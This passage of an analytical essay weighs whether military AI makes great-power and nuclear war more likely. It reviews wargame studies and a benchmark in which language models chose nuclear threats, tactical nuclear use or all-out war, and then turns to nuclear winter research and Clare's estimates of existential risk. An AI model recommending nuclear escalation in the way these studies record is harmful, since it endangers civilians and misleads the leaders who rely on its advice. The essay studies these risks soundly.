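Each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7% is one case and GPT-5.2's 14% is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war.

The press made the results sound worse than they were, though the rates of tactical nuclear use are still alarming. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeated the widely reported claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. In Payne's results, that figure is the share of games in which both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

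Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the story. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never used any of the eight options for conceding, even when they were losing.

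Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much larger sample of much simpler decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the situation. They gave each of eight models all 9,514 resulting prompts five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

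In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

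The large gap between the two studies' rates of nuclear use is partly due to their designs. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games without deadlines averaged about 22 turns. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The studies also used different scenarios and mostly different models.

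Neither experiment measures how likely governments are to use nuclear weapons. No real cities were at risk in Payne's games, and no human leaders played the same games for comparison. The benchmark used multiple-choice questions with no correct answers, so choosing a nuclear threat was not necessarily a mistake. The companies behind Payne's models have since released newer ones.

The experiments show that a government could get quite different advice if it used another model, reworded the question or asked again. To estimate the effect on war, researchers would also need to know how often leaders follow such advice in a crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. If so, having a human make the final decision would offer little protection.

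### How AI could make crises safer

AI could also give leaders more time to think before responding, if it recognised a launch sooner or exposed a false alarm. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Software might also prevent mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. Horowitz warns against trusting AI too little as well as too much, because a military that ignored a good warning system could miss its own errors.

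AI might also help rivals check that each side is keeping its agreements. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, list arms control, more reliable warning and more resilient deterrence among the opportunities that commercial technology offers. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests using AI to verify agreements about AI itself.

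Even without a full treaty, governments can take confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, giving notice of military activities and agreeing rules of conduct, to reduce the risk of a war that nobody intended. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced misunderstandings between American and Soviet ships. States would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy, so they would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

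These measures have limits. Horowitz says the incidents agreement would work best in peacetime and that the original reduced risk only mildly. Governments may refuse to share details that would reveal what their weapons can do or help a rival improve its own. Some would also be reluctant to give up automatic retaliation if they feared an attack could kill their leaders before they could respond.

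Traditional arms control is also in poor shape. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House nevertheless thinks that AI and nuclear weapons may be a promising area for new agreements, because concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation. It also argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for agreements made now to stay relevant for years.

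### Whether the direction of the effect is known

Garfinkel's first reservation, that AI might not be destabilising at all, still holds for military AI. Horowitz thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about whether AI increases or reduces nuclear stability, because militaries have so little experience with AI in nuclear systems. The contributors to his roundtable are collectively pessimistic about emerging technologies over the short to medium term, but they base this on plausible mechanisms rather than measurements.

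Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argued that AI in nuclear operations could reduce nuclear risk or have world-ending effects, depending on how well militaries used it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI a low priority for now and concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has used AI to support its operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp see modest progress towards human control of nuclear weapons and call the agreement with China a valuable first step.

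Researchers have a better idea than they did in 2018 of what the effect depends on. Horowitz predicts that states will take fewer risks with AI when they trust their second-strike capability. He also expects overconfidence in AI to be most dangerous while the technology is new, and to fade as officers learn what it can and cannot do. Officers may never catch up if the systems keep changing, although slow adoption would give them more time.

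Over the next several years, military AI seems somewhat more likely to make a great-power crisis more dangerous than to make it safer. Militaries are adopting it with little experience of how it fails, and the promises meant to contain it are still vague. The size of the added danger is much harder to judge, and it could be small if governments stay as cautious with nuclear weapons as Horowitz expects.

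## Whether a war would do lasting damage, and whether AI work could prevent it

Even if AI makes great-power war more likely, the longtermist argument works only if such a war would permanently damage humanity's prospects and work on AI is a good way to prevent it. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide by the researcher Stephen Clare, describes three ways conflict could affect the distant future. A war could destroy civilisation outright, war or the fear of it could make other catastrophes more likely, or a war could change which countries and values shape the world afterwards.

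How much each of these matters depends on the kind of war. A conventional war over Taiwan that ended within months would be mid-sized by historical standards. A repeat of the Second World War would be far worse, and a large nuclear exchange could be worse still.

### Destroying civilisation outright

Most wars are much too small to do this. Clare uses a data set of 95 wars between states since 1816, in which the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths and the Second World War almost 17 million. The Second World War killed about 66 million people including civilians, or 3% of the world's population. A war would have to kill more than a hundred times as many to cause human extinction.

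Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think a modern war could do permanent damage, as Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues in 2020.

A nuclear war could threaten people far from the fighting by causing a nuclear winter. Some of the soot from burning cities might rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall and harvests would fail, even in countries that nobody had attacked.

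The most authoritative recent assessment is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress commissioned. The committee reviewed existing research and did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, but stockpiles have shrunk since the Cold War, and the committee thought a country would probably use only about half its weapons.

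To predict the results of a nuclear war, scientists have to estimate what would burn, how high the soot would rise, how the climate would respond, and how crops and societies would fare. The uncertainty grows at every step. The National Academies committee found that climate models are fairly good, but that researchers know much less about how modern cities burn and how people would react. It concluded that nobody can yet give precise figures for the consequences of any particular nuclear war.

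In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) reports that scientists mostly agree that the planet would cool substantially if enough soot rose high enough into the atmosphere, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would send that much soot so high. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in keeping a first strike credible has affected their scientists' judgement, but accepts that the uncertainties are real. Better evidence about urban fires would help settle the question more than knowing where the scientists work.

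Research since then has not ruled out the worst outcomes. At the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, speakers described some scenarios in which temperatures would fall further than in the last ice age. Fish stocks would suffer too, so the sea could not easily make up for lost harvests. Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first studied nuclear winter, spoke at Stanford in October. According to CISAC's announcement of the talk, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, approaching the population of the planet, though the environmental deaths are difficult to predict. A United Nations panel will report on the subject in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects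 of Nuclear War*.

Even billions of deaths would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. Clare guesses that they eventually would, but it could take a very long time, and another disaster might kill them first. The United States spent about $150 billion in today's money helping western Europe recover after the Second World War, but a much larger war might leave no rich country able to provide such help.

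### Clare's estimates

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, which suggests a risk of 2% a year. If that risk never changes and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such war in 80 years is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%.

But the risk may have fallen. On the same assumptions, there was only a 20% chance of getting from 1945 to the present without a great-power war. Nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions could all help explain the long peace. Luck is still a reasonable explanation at those odds, though, and there were several close calls during the Cold War. Giving some weight to both possibilities, Clare estimated a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100.

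Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. This is higher than the 45% figure would imply if the risk were spread evenly over the century, because Clare also considered forecasts and current tensions. The estimate covers wars of every size, and Clare expects the next great-power war to cause fewer than a million casualties. In March 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a world war with more than ten million deaths before 2050 at 20%.

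Clare puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The upper end is based on a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which implies that any war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high, because the model extrapolates to wars far larger than any in the data and because leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone died. He settles on 1%.

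Clare bases the lower end of his range on an earlier estimate by 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons pose a direct existential risk of about 0.01% over the next hundred years. He attributes half of that risk to major conflict and assumes that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and future weapons each add the same 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%. He then doubles both ends of the range to allow for wars that would not kill everyone but would change the course of history for the worse.

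This is mostly guesswork, as Clare acknowledges. There is no particular reason for AI or biological weapons to carry the same risk as nuclear weapons, and the top of the range is forty times the bottom. Still, the range gives some idea of how far Garfinkel's second reservation applies. If there is about an even chance of a great-power war this century, between one in 1,000 and one in 25 such wars would do permanent damage, so the great majority would not even at the top of the range.

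### Making other catastrophes more likely

War can also be an existential risk factor, which the EA Forum's reference page *existential risk factor* defines as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Rivalry between great powers can add to this risk even if they never go to war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but during their rivalry the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing a treaty against them in 1972.

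Clare gives more recent examples. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan. That year, after invading Ukraine, Russia reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the treaty on biological weapons.

A mid-sized war could therefore do lasting harm without killing many people by historical standards, if it destroyed cooperation just when governments needed to agree on limits to dangerous AI. Another war on the scale of the Second World War could also push governments to take risks with new weapons, as that war did with the atomic bomb. Nuclear war could leave the survivors less able to cope with a pandemic or another war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and trade far from the explosions. A very large exchange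 might, however, delay advanced AI by destroying the industries needed to build it.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to the existential risk humanity faces in the next hundred years, as quoted by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He put the total existential risk at one in six. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he thought nuclear war had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in that time. On Ord's figures, about nine-tenths or more of the danger from great-power war comes from something other than nuclear weapons. He meant the figures to show only the right order of magnitude, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

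Much of the remaining danger could involve AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 10% chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI this century. If rivalry between states raised that risk by a tenth, for instance by encouraging developers to neglect safety, it would add one percentage point. But Garfinkel put the total existential risk from AI at 0.1% to 1%. Raising that by a tenth would add 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

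How much war matters as a risk factor therefore depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. This is awkward for anyone who, like Garfinkel, came to put relatively more weight on instability after losing confidence in the arguments about accidents. If accidents are unlikely, it matters less that war would make them somewhat more likely.

### Deciding who shapes the future

Before the Second World War, most of the world was autocratic, and fascists ruled several of the most powerful countries. The Allied victory led to institutions built around human rights and international cooperation, and many countries became democracies afterwards. In 2018, Garfinkel mentioned the outcome of that war as an example of something that might have effects for centuries. But he struggled to think of many things, apart from the major religions, that had clearly lasted that long.

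AI could make the results of a war last longer. Clare worries that a victorious authoritarian state could use digital surveillance to entrench its power around the world. The winner might also gain control of the most advanced AI and, in an extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage. These effects depend more on who gains power than on how many people the war kills. A conventional war could determine who controls Taiwan's chip factories, whereas a large nuclear exchange might ruin both sides and leave countries that had stayed out with the most influence over the future.

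This gives longtermists a weaker reason to prevent war than it may seem. A war's outcome could make the distant future better or worse, and it is hard to know in advance which. Clare makes this point about the Second World War, so he concentrates on clearly bad effects, such as mass death and the development of dangerous weapons. Saving millions of lives is a good enough reason to prevent a war, but it does not show that preventing the war would leave the world better off centuries later.

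### How much of the risk AI might add

If AI increased the chance of great-power war by a quarter without changing how severe wars are, the direct existential risk from such wars would also rise by a quarter. On Clare's figures, that is an increase of between 0.0125 and 0.5 percentage points.

Clare's range may already include AI, though. He adds up five dangers, including AI, to get the lower end, and he mentions competition over AI as a reason to expect war. If the range already reflects the whole increase, AI accounts for a fifth of it.

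| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Clare's estimate of existential risk directly from war | 0.05% | 2% |
| AI's contribution, if the estimate leaves AI out | 0.0125 points | 0.5 points |
| AI's contribution, if the estimate includes it | 0.01 points | 0.4 points |
| Benefit of removing 1% of AI's contribution, if the estimate includes it | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last row is there because no project could remove all of AI's contribution. The one per cent figure is arbitrary and might be optimistic even for everyone working on the problem together. The table leaves out war's effect on other risks and the possibility that AI will make wars deadlier or less deadly.

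A survey from August 2020 gives a rough idea of how experts compared war with other dangers from AI. The organisers asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Of those researchers, 75 replied. In the war scenario, people deliberately used AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons in a war that developments in AI had made worse, and the catastrophe would not have happened without those developments.

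The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, so the researchers as a group considered war about as likely a cause as misaligned superintelligence. But they disagreed widely, and for each scenario at least one person gave an answer of 70% or more. Their median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey does not show how likely the researchers thought an AI catastrophe was. If war accounted for a tenth of Garfinkel's 0.1% to 1%, the risk would be 0.01% to 0.1%, which is similar to the lower figures in the table. But both sets of figures are guesses, and the survey is more than six years old.

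### Other ways to prevent a war

Garfinkel doubts whether AI is the best starting point for preventing war. He told Lempel and colleagues, as part of his reasoning, that changes in military technology have arguably not been the main reason some periods are more dangerous than others. He suggested that people might have more leverage working on relations with China, American foreign policy or the choice of national leaders.

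Garfinkel was not sure that AI mattered most even among new military technologies. Hypersonic missiles are fast and hard to intercept, and they could increase the risk of war if the United States came to believe it could not withstand an attack by them. He said he knew very little about these missiles. He also thought AI might not have important military uses for quite a while, but this point is much weaker now that armies use AI to find targets in Ukraine.

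In 2018, Garfinkel also thought it was easier to defend a minimum level of existential risk for nuclear war than for AI, for which he could not set one with any confidence. The world has come close to nuclear war before, so one could plausibly happen within a century. He thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. If there were a 10% chance of a nuclear war and a 1% chance of never recovering from it, the existential risk would be 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's estimate.

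Clare suspects that most people would do more good by working on a specific danger than on great-power relations in general. Reducing tension would help with all five dangers in his estimate, but he guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Making a tenth of the progress on five problems is worth about half as much as working on one of them directly. A person would therefore have to be at least two or three times better suited to preventing war to do more good that way. Clare calls this calculation very rough.

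It is also hard to know what to recommend. Scholars of international relations disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. Larger nuclear arsenals might make great-power war less likely but more destructive. When an audience member asked Garfinkel in 2018 what governments should do about AI, he was reluctant to suggest any major policy. He preferred modest steps, such as building expertise and improving contact between governments and companies.

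Many more people work on preventing war than on existential risks from AI. Clare assumes that 250,000 US government employees work on issues broadly related to great-power war and that 5% of their effort goes to the problems he considers most important. He assumes the same share for 10,000 researchers at universities and think tanks. This gives the equivalent of about 13,000 people, and including other countries could double or triple the total. In 2018, Garfinkel counted fewer than a hundred people working on the long-term risks of AI, and 80,000 Hours later estimated about 400. Even that estimate is probably far too low now, because effective altruists have shifted so far towards AI.

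These counts do not measure how many people work on AI and war together. Most research on AI safety would do little to prevent a war over Taiwan, and making AI more reliable could make it more useful to armies. The best reply to Garfinkel's doubts is that few people understand both AI and geopolitics, and Clare says such experts are "sorely needed". They could work out how to verify limits on AI development, or design confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. This work might reduce the risks of both war and accidents, but neither Clare nor Garfinkel has estimated by how much.
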